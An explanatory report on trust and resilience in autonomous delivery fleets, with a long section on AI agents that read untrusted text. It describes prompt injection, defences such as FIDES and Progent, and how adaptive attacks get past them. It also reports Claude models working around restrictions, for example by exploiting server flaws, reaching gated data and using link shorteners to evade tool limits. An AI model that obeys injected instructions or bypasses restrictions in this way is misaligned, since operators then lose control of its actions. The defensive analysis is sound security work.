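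In *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems*, Francos, Garces and colleagues (2026) combined evidence about vehicles' positions with evidence about their behaviour. They simulated 35 honest vehicles in a part of San Francisco with 1,026 intersections, and based demand on real taxi records. A central server matched vehicles to passengers using the vehicles' reported positions, and changed assignments as new requests came in. They averaged the results over 100 runs, each covering two days.

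A dishonest vehicle falsely reported that it was at a waiting passenger's pickup point, preferably a point that an honest vehicle was about to reach. The server could then assign the passenger to the dishonest vehicle and send the honest one elsewhere. The dishonest vehicle never collected the passenger, who had to wait for another vehicle or give up.

One dishonest vehicle was enough to destabilise the fleet, meaning that the number of waiting and cancelled requests kept growing instead of levelling off. The vehicle would have had only one vote in 36 if the fleet had decided by voting, but here it could interfere with one request after another and never spent time carrying passengers.

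The test was severe because the fleet had no spare capacity and the attackers knew the outstanding requests, the server's assignment rule and which vehicles were honest. The fleet had no spare capacity because 35 was the smallest number of honest vehicles in the stable baseline. But the attackers could do damage even when they limited the distance between their false and true positions, and these smaller lies were harder to detect.

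The server's defence gives each vehicle two scores. The position score depends on how well the vehicle's reported position matches an independent reference. Francos and colleagues calibrated this score with recordings of real satellite spoofing against aerial and ground vehicles. The server averages the score over 67 minutes and classifies the vehicle as adversarial if the average is below about 0.67.

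A vehicle's behaviour score starts with one good point and one bad point. Each pickup adds a quarter of a good point. The vehicle gets a quarter of a bad point if a request expires while assigned to it, and another quarter if it should have reached a passenger before the request ended but did not make the pickup. The score is the good points divided by all the points, and the server classes the vehicle as adversarial if it is confident enough that the score is 0.1 or less. A vehicle that never collects anyone reaches a score of 0.1 after 32 penalties.

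The server permanently removes any vehicle that does badly on either score. A vehicle must do well on both to count as cooperative. The server treats all other vehicles as suspects but continues to give them work.

The position score caught some attackers early, and the behaviour score later caught others whose false positions were less obvious. Using both scores left the fewest attackers in service and caused the least disruption, measured by waiting and cancelled requests.

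Francos and colleagues also tested a planner that simulates future demand before it chooses an assignment. The planner assumes that every vehicle will do its job, so undetected attackers could make it perform worse than the simpler method. When it looked only ten minutes ahead, cancellations could keep accumulating even after the attackers were removed. Looking further ahead allowed service to stabilise. With 49 honest vehicles and one attacker, a planner that looked 30 minutes ahead did better than the simpler method, probably because the spare vehicles could clear the backlog from before detection.

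When the server removes an honest vehicle by mistake, it also does the most harm to a fleet without spares. The behaviour score alone removed no honest vehicles in the tests, and the two scores together removed few. Francos and colleagues warn about the lost capacity but do not measure its effect. When removal is permanent, even rare mistakes add up. If each honest vehicle had a 1 in 200 chance of wrongful removal each day, a fleet of 35 would lose about five in a month.

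An attacker could cause such mistakes on purpose. A thief with a transmitter could spoof honest vehicles' receivers until their position scores fell and the server removed those vehicles. He could also exploit the behaviour score. Suppose the server reassigns a job from an honest vehicle to a dishonest one, and the request then expires. The server penalises the honest vehicle too if it should have arrived by then. Honest vehicles probably make enough pickups to stay well above the 0.1 limit, but a stricter limit would make this attack more effective.

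The dishonest vehicles in these tests never served anyone. If pickups made up slightly more than a tenth of a vehicle's recorded outcomes, its behaviour score would stay above 0.1 indefinitely. If it also falsified its positions only modestly, the server would treat it as a suspect but keep giving it work. Francos and colleagues leave attackers that do some honest work to future research.

### How attackers exploit a good record

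If every outcome counts for one point, the behaviour score becomes

(good + 1) / (total + 2)

A new component starts at 0.5, and one with 98 good reports out of 98 scores 99/100, or 0.990. If it then sends the vehicle a false report, its score falls only to 99/101, or 0.980. It would take 99 false reports in a row to bring the score below 0.5, while a new component would fall to 0.33 after one.

This is reasonable for faults, but a thief who has compromised a cloud service can let it work correctly for 98 loads worth £10 each, then send the vehicle to an empty yard when it is carrying £10,000 of prescription drugs.

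The company should estimate the chance of compromise separately from the score. Suppose it initially puts the chance that an attacker controls the service at 1 percent. An honest service would send a valuable load to an empty yard once in 10,000 reports, and a compromised one once in 100. After one such report, the chance that the service is compromised rises to about 50 percent, although its score is still 0.980.

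The company could also weight each report by the value at stake. If £10 counts as one unit, 98 safe loads of £10 and one loss of £10,000 give a score of 99/1,100, or 0.09. The score reflects the size of the loss, but only after the thief has taken the drugs. To limit the loss in advance, the company can restrict a component to loads not much more valuable than those it has already handled safely.

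Another remedy is to give old reports less weight. If each new report reduces the weight of all earlier ones by a tenth, a very long record counts as only about ten reports. One betrayal then lowers the score from 0.92 to 0.83, but 20 good reports bring it back to 0.91. An attacker can therefore behave well for a while and then betray again.

Counting each bad report 20 times would have lowered the original score from 0.990 to 0.825. It would also penalize honest faults more heavily and give an attacker more reason to frame an honest component.

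### Readmission and fresh identities

A server that makes mistakes may permanently remove honest components. As alternatives to permanent removal, Francos and colleagues suggest temporary quarantine, lower priority for work, extra checks, and readmission after more evidence.

The rule for obeying a doubtful command also applies to readmitting a vehicle. If an honest vehicle earns £100 a day and a compromised one loses £1,900, the company should readmit a vehicle only when its chance of being compromised is below 100/(100 + 1,900), or 5 percent. A vehicle with a 50 percent chance of being compromised should stay out of service.

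Waiting does little to lower that chance, because an attacker can wait too. Replacing the vehicle's keys and rebuilding its software from a clean copy should help much more, as long as the company also fixes the weakness that let the attacker in.

The vehicle can then go through a trial period in which the server checks its reports but does not act on them. About 300 correct reports in a row would be good evidence that its error rate is below 1 percent, but an attacker can also send 300 correct reports. After a suspected attack, the company should therefore restrict what the vehicle carries as well. If a thief had to make 300 honest deliveries at a cost of £2 each before he could steal a load, a £500 limit on the load's value would leave him £100 worse off. The limit would not deter a saboteur who does not care about profit.

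All these rules assume that the company can recognise a component it has removed. Under the simple formula, a component with a score of 0.33 could return under a new name and start again at 0.5. An attacker could also use many names at once to outvote honest components or exceed the assumed number of liars. Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack* named this attack and showed that it is always possible without a central authority, except under unrealistic assumptions, such as that all participants have similar resources.

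*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers into eleven approaches. About half either recommended certified identities or described the problem without solving it. The fleet study avoided the problem by assuming attackers could not create new identities.

A delivery company has an advantage over an open network because it decides which vehicles join its fleet. It can tie each identity to a security chip in a particular vehicle and keep a record of past removals under that identity. It can also start newcomers with a score no higher than that of a component that has misbehaved, so that changing identities brings no benefit, though honest newcomers would then take longer to become useful.

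A certificate does not prevent an attacker from taking over a vehicle that already has a good record, so after a compromise the company should make the rebuilt vehicle earn its score again. An identity is harder to tie to software than to a vehicle, because anyone can easily start another copy of an AI agent. The company should attach an agent's record to the person or organisation responsible for it, so that a new copy does not start with a clean record.

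## AI agents that read untrusted text

The delivery company might use an AI agent to answer customers' emails. An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text, chooses what to do next. This agent can also look up orders and ask the cloud service to change a vehicle's route. It might read an email that complains about a late parcel and then tells it to change the route of the vehicle carrying prescription drugs so that the vehicle goes to the empty yard. If the agent complies, the cloud service will sign the command and the vehicle will treat it as genuine.

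In a prompt injection, an outsider puts instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a message from another agent. The attacker needs only a way to put text where the agent will read it, not a password or a transmitter.

The agent cannot ignore all emailed requests, because most of them come from real customers. The rule for a vehicle that receives a doubtful command also applies here. The agent can accept a higher chance of attack for a request to change the delivery time than for a request to change the route, because a hostile change of route would do far more harm.

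### Data that becomes commands

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection as a new case of an old weakness, in which data and commands travel through the same channel. Websites had this weakness when they inserted visitors' text directly into database commands, because a visitor who typed part of a command could change what the database did. Programmers solved the problem by fixing the structure of the command before adding the visitor's text, so that the database would treat that text only as data.

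This solution relies on the strict grammar of database commands, but a language model receives the company's instructions and the customer's email as one stream of ordinary language. It has also learned in training to follow instructions wherever they appear. Narisetty and colleagues cite research in which neither careful wording nor extra training reliably made models distinguish between the two kinds of text.

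Developers have tried two kinds of remedy. One lowers *p* by training the model, or a filter in front of it, to recognise hostile text, much as verification does in a zero-trust system. The other assumes that hostile text will sometimes fool the model and lowers *L* by limiting what the agent can do when that happens, as limited access does in a zero-trust system.

### Recognising hostile text

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences, most of which rely on recognising attacks. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user rather than an outsider tries to make the model misbehave. Most of the defences' designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had tested against fixed collections of known attacks or weak automated ones. Attackers who could adapt their attempts to the defence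 succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve.

Two of the defences add text to the model's input, either to mark which parts it should trust or to repeat the user's request after the untrusted material. The researchers tested both on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Against a model trained on examples of attacks, adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 2 percent to 96 percent. They also got past three of four filters more than 90 percent of the time, and past the fourth 71 percent.

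Another defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a hidden request and compares the results. Attackers who knew how it worked succeeded 95 percent of the time, and those who did not still succeeded 76 percent of the time.

Hostile text is hard to filter because it need not look hostile. A customer and a thief might use the same words to ask for delivery to a new address. A filter strict enough to stop the thief would stop many customers too. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

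*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also found that defences, including MELON, that had done well against fixed attacks let through up to 50 percent of adaptive ones. The cases and attackers differed from those in the earlier study, so the lower figure does not show that the defences had improved.

### Limiting what hostile text can cause

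*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a design that limits what the agent can do. Ordinary code labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted. The user's request is trusted, an email from a stranger is untrusted, and anything based on both is untrusted. A second label lists who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

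Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise her three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads the emails also chooses the recipient, so a hostile email could make it send the summary to someone else. FIDES separates the two jobs:

1. The main model reads the user's request and asks for the emails.
2. The code stores the emails and gives the main model only a name for them, such as "emails-1".
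3. The main model asks a second model to summarise "emails-1". The second model can read the emails but cannot take any other action. The code stores its summary under another name and labels it untrusted.
4. The main model asks the code to send the stored summary to the colleague.
5. The code checks the labels. The main model chose the action and the recipient without seeing any untrusted text, so the code sends the message.

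A hostile email can still spoil the summary, for example by making the second model leave it empty, but the email cannot change who receives the summary.

Some tasks depend on what the emails contain. If the user wants the agent to add a meeting to her calendar whenever someone requests one by email, the main model has to be told whether there is such a request. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no. A hostile email might cause the wrong answer, but it can't pass new instructions to the main model through a yes or no. The second model then stores the date and the guests, and the code passes them to the calendar without showing them to the main model. A yes based on an untrusted email is still untrusted, so the delivery company has to decide which actions a yes may trigger. It might allow a change of delivery time but not of route.

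### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They left out the yes-or-no feature because most tasks did not need it. The table gives the number of successful attacks and the percentage of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
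| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75 | 70 | 99 | 93 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37 | 73 | 38 | 20 |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59 | 41 | 53 | 48 |

The label checks stopped every attack, even on the ordinary agent. Hiding the emails from the main model mainly let more legitimate work pass the checks. On average across the four areas, the ordinary agent completed 84 percent of tasks without the checks and 42 percent with them, while FIDES completed 50 percent. With o1, a model better at reasoning, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 points to 16.

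Many of the failures were intentional. Some banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A user who asks an agent to pay an attached bill wants untrusted text to cause a payment, and the labels cannot distinguish a real bill from a fake one. The agent can ask her to approve the payment, but people who approve many requests may stop reading them carefully.

CaMeL, a related design, seems to lose less task performance. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It also processed nearly three times as much text as the undefended agent. The two defenses used different models, so these figures do not show which is better.

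The zeros in the table depend on correct labels. To get a clear baseline, Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. The delivery company will not have a list of future attacks. It might label emails as untrusted but forget the order-form box where customers write directions to their door. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed version of FIDES treats data with a missing label as trusted. Labels also fail if an employee pastes a stranger's text into her own request.

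### Do the limits hold against adaptive attackers?

Designers of these systems have mostly tested them against fixed attacks, just as the designers of filters did. Narisetty and colleagues therefore tested Progent with an adaptive attack. Progent checks each action against rules about what the agent may do in the current task. A language model writes these rules and can loosen them as the task proceeds, so the researchers aimed their attack at that model.

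Fixed attacks succeeded 25.8 percent of the time on average without Progent and 4.2 percent of the time with it. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6 percent of the time with Progent. But the share of tasks the agent completed under fixed attacks fell from 45 percent to 27 percent, and Progent needed about 15 times as many calls to the model.

Progent might still be worth using. Suppose a completed task is worth £2 and a successful attack costs £10,000. If Progent also prevented about 18 percent of tasks when there was no attack, it would pay for itself once more than about one task in 6,000 contained an attack, not counting the cost of the extra calls. For an agent that only suggests restaurants, Progent would probably cost more than it saved.

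The test was small, with one weak model and eight user tasks in each of three areas, and the researchers work for a company that builds security tools of this kind. They also note that the low figure may reflect a weak attack. *AutoDojo* (2026) provides some further support. It tested an adaptive attack on five defences that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks, and the attack regained some success against all except Progent.

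*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on models that were supposed to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it, which leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This record, like the vehicle's 10,000 clean trips, is weaker evidence than it looks. Code can also check for a known password much more easily than it can judge whether a change of route is honest.

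Limiting an agent's actions does not prevent every harm. An attacker can still distort a summary that a person then acts on, or try to reach a goal using only permitted actions. The CaMeL paper also reports ways information could leak through the pattern of an agent's actions, even when the code blocked direct transfers.

### Messages between agents

The company might use one agent to read customers' emails and write notes to a second agent, which dispatches vehicles. If the dispatch agent trusts the first agent's notes more than it would trust the emails themselves, a thief can make his instruction more credible by getting the first agent to pass it on. The note may come from the right address with a valid signature and still repeat what the thief wrote.

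Suppose ten agents read outside text and each has a 3 percent chance of passing on a hostile instruction. If their mistakes are independent and the dispatch agent trusts every note, an attacker who writes to all ten has a 26 percent chance of success. He would have a 3 percent chance if the dispatch agent read his email itself and were equally hard to fool. Ten copies of the same model would probably make many of the same mistakes, so his chance might be below 26 percent if he sent them all the same email, but he could send each one different text. A vote among the ten would be a poor safeguard because an email that fooled one copy would probably fool many others, and agreement methods such as Lamport's assume a limit on the number of traitors.

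Nasr and colleagues attacked agents one at a time, so their success rates do not measure how often a second agent would act on what the first passed on. A company that uses teams of agents should test this directly by giving an agent the same instruction once in an outside email and once in a note from another agent on its team.

*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) gives several reasons not to trust an agent as much as a human colleague. A company can question or discipline an employee who approves a bad change, but when an agent approves one, nobody is responsible unless the company has decided who is. Anyone who can influence what an agent reads may be able to steer it, whereas an outsider has to deceive an employee. Agents tend to sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong, while employees often say when they are unsure. Agents also produce work faster than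 people can review it.

Narisetty and colleagues treat other agents' messages, and an agent's own stored notes, as untrusted. A less restrictive approach would carry FIDES's labels from one agent to the next, so that a note based on a stranger's email stays untrusted however many agents rewrite it. But most notes in a delivery company depend on something a customer wrote, so nearly everything would soon be untrusted. The agents would then have to pass on many requests as short answers from a fixed list, such as "change the time" or "no change".

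### How to test a trust procedure

A test should let the attacker know the defence, see the result of each attempt and try again, whether it is testing an AI agent, a satellite check or a rule for removing dishonest vehicles. The number of attempts also matters. In results Narisetty and colleagues cite for Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 4.7 percent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. A company that tested each case with only one attempt would have badly underestimated a persistent attacker. Some cases were evidently much harder than others, because a hundred attempts would have succeeded in 99 percent of cases if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

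The attacker's skill also matters. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Attacks reused from a public contest among human testers now succeed less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers then had 16 AI agents work together on new attacks, with up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. In one scenario, the target had just booked a tutoring session, and the attackers tried to make it record someone's blood pressure.

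Researchers can give injected instructions harmless goals to test whether a model sticks to the user's task, rather than whether it recognises a dangerous action. Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful result. A thief might need an agent to change a delivery time, update a phone number and send out a locker code, each of which is routine.

The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt. Gemini 3.6 Flash was the weakest of the Gemini models and Gemini 4 Argon the strongest.

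| Target | Attacked by Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 attempts | Attacked by Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts | Attacked by Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

A company that tested Gemini 4 Argon with only the weaker attacker would have seen no successful attacks, but the stronger attacker, with more attempts, succeeded in about a third of the scenarios. A good test result therefore becomes outdated as better attackers become available, even if the defence stays the same.

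Attackers also did better when they could learn from one scenario to the next. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash without a list of known methods, the target resisted in 35 percent of scenarios. When the attackers could record what had worked and reuse it, the figure fell to 5 percent. Tests that erase what the attacker has learned after each scenario would not measure this improvement, even though a thief who robs many vehicles will remember what worked.

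Kurakin and colleagues turned off Google's protections outside the models for these tests. In a smaller test with those protections on, their attackers succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with 25 attempts in each. The tests differ too much to show how much the protections helped. Human attackers are also worth including in tests, because in a comparison by Nasr and colleagues, a group of human testers succeeded in all of the selected cases, while an automated attack succeeded in 69 percent.

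An attack on a defended system may fail only because the attack is weak. *RAISED* (2026) describes a defence that its designers also tried to test with an adaptive, automated attacker. In most set-ups the attacker never had even a partial success to learn from, so it could not improve. The designers did not count this as evidence of robustness and claimed only that the defence resists fixed attacks. Testers can partly check for a weak attack by running it without the defence. In Narisetty and colleagues' test of the defence Progent, attacks on office tasks never succeeded even without it, so those tasks could not show how well it works.

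Testers should also count completed tasks, since an agent can resist every attack by refusing every request. They should check how successful attacks are identified. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks on FIDES with label checks, but Costa and colleagues examined them by hand and judged that none had really succeeded.

### Agents that work around restrictions

An agent can also act wrongly when no attacker is involved. In July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one page of a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it when Anthropic told them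 in October.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal impact. It calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

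By the definitions used here, this is a fault because nobody intended it. But unlike a corroded connector, an agent that keeps looking for ways to finish its task can find gaps in a restriction, much as an adaptive attacker does. A safeguard designed only to withstand random errors may therefore fail.

Labels like those in FIDES would not necessarily help. Suppose the dispatch agent has to deliver a parcel by five o'clock and the only quick route is a private road. It might fill in the owner's online form and claim to have permission. Its instructions came from the company, so every label would be "trusted". A rule that the agent may not submit forms on other companies' websites would stop it, whatever the reason for the attempt.

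Anthropic has said it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that it has also cut off live web access in all its internal tests. The delivery company can test its own agents in a copy of its systems that has no connection to real vehicles or websites. It can give them tasks that they cannot finish within the rules and count how often they stop and report the problem.

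## What common fallbacks do under attack

An AI agent uses a fallback when it stops and reports a problem instead of looking for a way around a restriction. The delivery vehicle has several other fallbacks. Engineers developed nearly all of them to handle faults, so the company has to ask what an attacker could gain by triggering each one.

### Stopping safely

A vehicle stops when it can no longer drive reliably, for example because mud covers its cameras or a steering motor fails. A stopped vehicle does little harm, and other traffic can usually go round it, provided that its brakes work and it does not stop somewhere dangerous, such as a level crossing. An aircraft in flight cannot use this fallback.

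An attacker might stop a vehicle to rob it, block a road or make the company look unreliable. He may not need a transmitter or access to any computer. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, studied planners, the programs that decide whether a vehicle keeps going, stops or changes lane. They searched for situations in which harmless objects make a vehicle stop unnecessarily.

To define a needless stop, the researchers wrote down conditions under which a vehicle should carry on, such as when a box is beside an empty lane rather than in it. Their program, PlanFuzz, took moments from simulated drives and added boxes, bicycles, pedestrians or other vehicles that met these conditions. If the planner still drove on, PlanFuzz measured how close the planner's calculations had come to a different decision, kept the closest cases and varied them. Starting from scenes known to lead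 to a flaw, PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find one. A general-purpose testing program found none in 24 hours.

PlanFuzz found seven flaws in two versions of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and two in Autoware, another open-source system. Of the nine, seven could cause a permanent stop, one could keep a vehicle from ever making a lane change it needed, and one could cause an emergency stop. In one simulation, a vehicle running Autoware stopped on a clear road because of cardboard boxes beside the road, and was still there half an hour later. The researchers also manually drove a real car past a similar arrangement in a parking lot and fed the recorded sensor data to Autoware, which produced a decision to stop at every frame.

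One of the nine flaws was probably a programming mistake. The other eight came from deliberate caution, such as wide margins around objects or the assumption that a person standing near a crossing is about to step out. Narrower margins would prevent some needless stops but might cause collisions. Wan and colleagues suggest margins that shrink at low speed and software that recognises suspicious arrangements of objects, but they tested neither.

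These tests are dated and don't show how often a current vehicle would stop. The Apollo flaws were still present in version 6.0, the latest at the time, but Autoware's developers have since moved to a redesigned system, and some companies now use planners that learn from driving data instead of following hand-written rules. A learned planner might well have the same weakness if its training penalizes collisions heavily and delays only slightly.

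### Failing safe and failing secure

When the power fails, a fail-safe electric door lock opens so that people can escape from a fire, while a fail-secure one stays shut to keep intruders out. If power cuts are only accidents, a fail-safe lock adds little risk of burglary, because a burglar is unlikely to be outside at the time. But a burglar who can reach the power cable can open the door by cutting it. A fail-secure lock would keep him out but might trap people inside.

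Many buildings avoid the choice with a lock that stays shut from the outside and a mechanical handle that always opens it from the inside. This works because the burglar and the people escaping are on different sides of the door. It works less well if firefighters need to get in, or if a hospital has to keep some patients from leaving.

The delivery vehicle can similarly separate the two functions. Nobody rides in the parcel compartment, so its lock can fail secure, while the brakes fail safe. Safety and security conflict again when the vehicle stops, because stopping protects pedestrians but also gives a thief a stationary target. Which risk matters more depends partly on what the attacker wants.

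### Continuing with reduced function

If the vehicle loses a part it can manage without, it can drive more slowly, avoid difficult junctions or finish only the current delivery. This fallback suits a single broken sensor on an otherwise sound vehicle. The remaining parts must be good enough for the easier task and stay that way until it is finished.

Suppose the vehicle loses its satellite position and measures distance with wheel sensors that are wrong by 1 percent. Its position could be wrong by 20 metres after 2 kilometres and by 100 metres after 10, unless the cameras correct it. If the receiver is broken, the company can plan a short trip to a repair shop. But an attacker who follows the vehicle with a jammer can keep blocking the satellite signal while the error grows.

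The reduced mode also leaves the vehicle with less evidence. A thief who controls the cloud service's map might be unable to spoof the satellite signals that contradict it, but if he jams them, the vehicle stops using the one source that would have exposed the false map. The company should therefore require more evidence for unusual commands when the vehicle has fewer sources to check them against.

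### Switching to a simpler controller

The vehicle can also switch from a suspect component to an independent one, such as from the satellite receiver to the cameras. The Simplex architecture applies a version of this idea to control software. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it to safely test complex new controllers and update control systems while they were running. *S3A* (2012) lists remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics among the architecture's uses.

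Simplex has three parts. A complex controller does the normal driving and performs well, but nobody can fully verify it. A safety controller does much less and is simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly. A decision module checks the complex controller's commands and switches to the safety controller before the vehicle reaches a state the safety controller could not recover from.

Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 10 metres a second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. The decision module checks every 0.2 seconds, and the vehicle covers 2 metres between checks. If an obstacle is 14 metres ahead, the complex controller can keep its speed, because 12 metres will remain at the next check. If the obstacle is 11 metres ahead, only 9 metres would remain, so the module must switch now.

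The module does not need to know why a command is dangerous, because it switches the same way after a fault or an attack, as *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) explains for drones. This is a big advantage when there is no time to diagnose the cause.

However, *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a Simplex system stays safe only if the safety controller and decision module run correctly, and that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. An attacker who takes over a computer that runs all three parts can bypass the protection. *S3A* extends the design by monitoring the state of the computer as well as the movement of the machine, so that the decision module can react to malware in the complex controller.

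False sensor readings can also defeat the fallback, because both controllers and the decision module use sensor data. In the braking example, a false reading of 9 metres would make the vehicle stop on an empty road, and a false reading of 30 metres would make the module approve a command that leads to a crash. Because the safety controller often only halts the machine, anyone who can trigger the switch may be able to cause the needless stops that PlanFuzz found.

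The module also has to decide when to switch back to the complex controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a module that does so once the system is safe and stable. This makes sense after a brief software error. After an attack, however, the vehicle may be stable only because the safety controller is working, and the attacker may still be present. The company should rebuild the complex controller from a clean copy before the vehicle uses it again.

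### Returning to base

Many drones fly back to their launch point when they lose contact with the operator. A delivery vehicle might return to its depot after losing its radio link or finding a worn part that could get worse. To get there, it needs enough charge, a clear route and a correct estimate of its position, and it must be able to drive without any part that has failed.

If a vehicle returns to its depot whenever it loses its radio link, a thief who jams the link knows roughly which way it will go and can wait for it. If he can also spoof its position, the vehicle may end up somewhere else while its navigation system shows it at the depot. A vehicle that does get back may carry malware and connect to the same network as the rest of the fleet. The company could reduce these risks by sending suspect vehicles to a separate bay with no network connection, and by choosing among several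 refuges instead of always using the depot.

### Isolating the suspect part

A damaged sensor that keeps sending bad data can disrupt the components that use it, so engineers may want the vehicle to disconnect the sensor. This requires identifying the right sensor, finding everything that depends on it, and having a way to disconnect it. An attacker can exploit this fallback by making a working component appear faulty so that the vehicle disconnects it, just as an attacker could get trustworthy vehicles removed from a fleet by spoofing their receivers.

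Isolating a component before an attack keeps it from contaminating the rest of the system. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas said in 2024 that the latest guidance from the main airlines was to shut off GPS inputs long before entering conflict areas (UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, *Israel GPS spoofing for Defense also affecting civilian planes*, 2024). The aircraft loses good data for part of the flight but never takes in the bad data. This requires a way to switch the input off, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warns in slides that crews may be unable to identify a false satellite signal or to deselect it.

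### Handing over to a person

A remote operator can handle situations that the designers did not foresee, such as a police officer waving traffic onto the pavement. Operators may not take over well, however, and even a perfect one with a working radio link and an accurate view of the street can run out of time.

Suppose one operator watches six vehicles, and each needs her help 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. Two or more would then need her at once only about 0.15 percent of the time. But one jammer near the depot could make all six call her together. If she spends four minutes on each, the last vehicle waits 20 minutes, and it may be the only one a thief wants.

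Handover can also fail without an attacker. Wan and colleagues describe a video in which a driverless Waymo car got stuck near traffic cones that were not blocking the road. The car called for remote help twice, which made the problem worse, and a road crew had to come. The incident delayed the trip by more than ten minutes.

### Satellite navigation at sea

Interference with satellite navigation has forced ships and aircraft to use many of these fallbacks. The term for satellite navigation in official notices is GNSS, which covers the American GPS, the European Galileo and similar systems.

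On 10 May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* describes abnormal positions in the ship's tracking data. The law firm HFW reports that the ship appeared to be further south than it was, and at one point 80 kilometres inland. Spoofing is a likely explanation, but no official inquiry has established it. Interference near an accident may not be its cause. The tanker *Front Eagle*'s identification signals were repeatedly spoofed before a collision off the United Arab Emirates that June, but according to HFW the spoofing played no part in the collision.

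On 4 October 2025, Qatar's transport ministry imposed a nationwide safe stop by ordering all vessels in its waters to halt navigation. A Joint Maritime Information Center advisory (JMIC, 2025) described interference in the region that week with electronic charts, radar plotting, ship identification and distress equipment. These systems drew on GPS, Galileo and the Russian GLONASS, but all three depend on satellite signals.

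Admiralty (2025), the UK's chart publisher, advised crews to use sources that work differently. They can take bearings on buoys and landmarks, compare the radar picture with the chart, check the depth, and calculate a position from the ship's course and speed. These traditional methods take time and practice. In *Staying alert to jamming and spoofing*, Shaw (2025) notes that ships have fewer independent electronic backups than aircraft, and that crews still find the position on an electronic chart compelling even when they suspect it is wrong.

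In October 2026 the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency told shipowners and ports to plan for operating without satellite navigation. Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026), which quotes the notice, reports that many alternative technologies are unlikely to be widely available soon. For now, much of the fallback at sea is visual lookout by trained crew.

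### Satellite navigation in the air

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) considers spoofing a greater safety risk than jamming. EASA's July 2026 bulletin, *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations*, explains that crews usually notice jamming at once because systems stop receiving signals. Spoofing may take longer to notice, and no cockpit alert distinguishes between the two.

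Spoofing can also trigger false safety warnings. An aircraft's terrain warning system compares its position with a map of the ground. If a false position puts the aircraft near a mountain, the system tells the pilots to pull up. EASA reports that some crews responded by climbing steeply without coordinating with air traffic control. Terrain warnings also take priority over warnings about other aircraft. The pilots cannot mute the spoken warning while they decide whether to ignore it or carry out a mandatory evasive manoeuvre that may be unnecessary, a dilemma described in the FAA slides.

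The effects of spoofing may outlast the false signal. According to EASA, an aircraft that has left the affected area can still show a misleading position later in the flight, including on approach. The effects may also begin late, according to the FAA's interference guide, as reproduced in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026).

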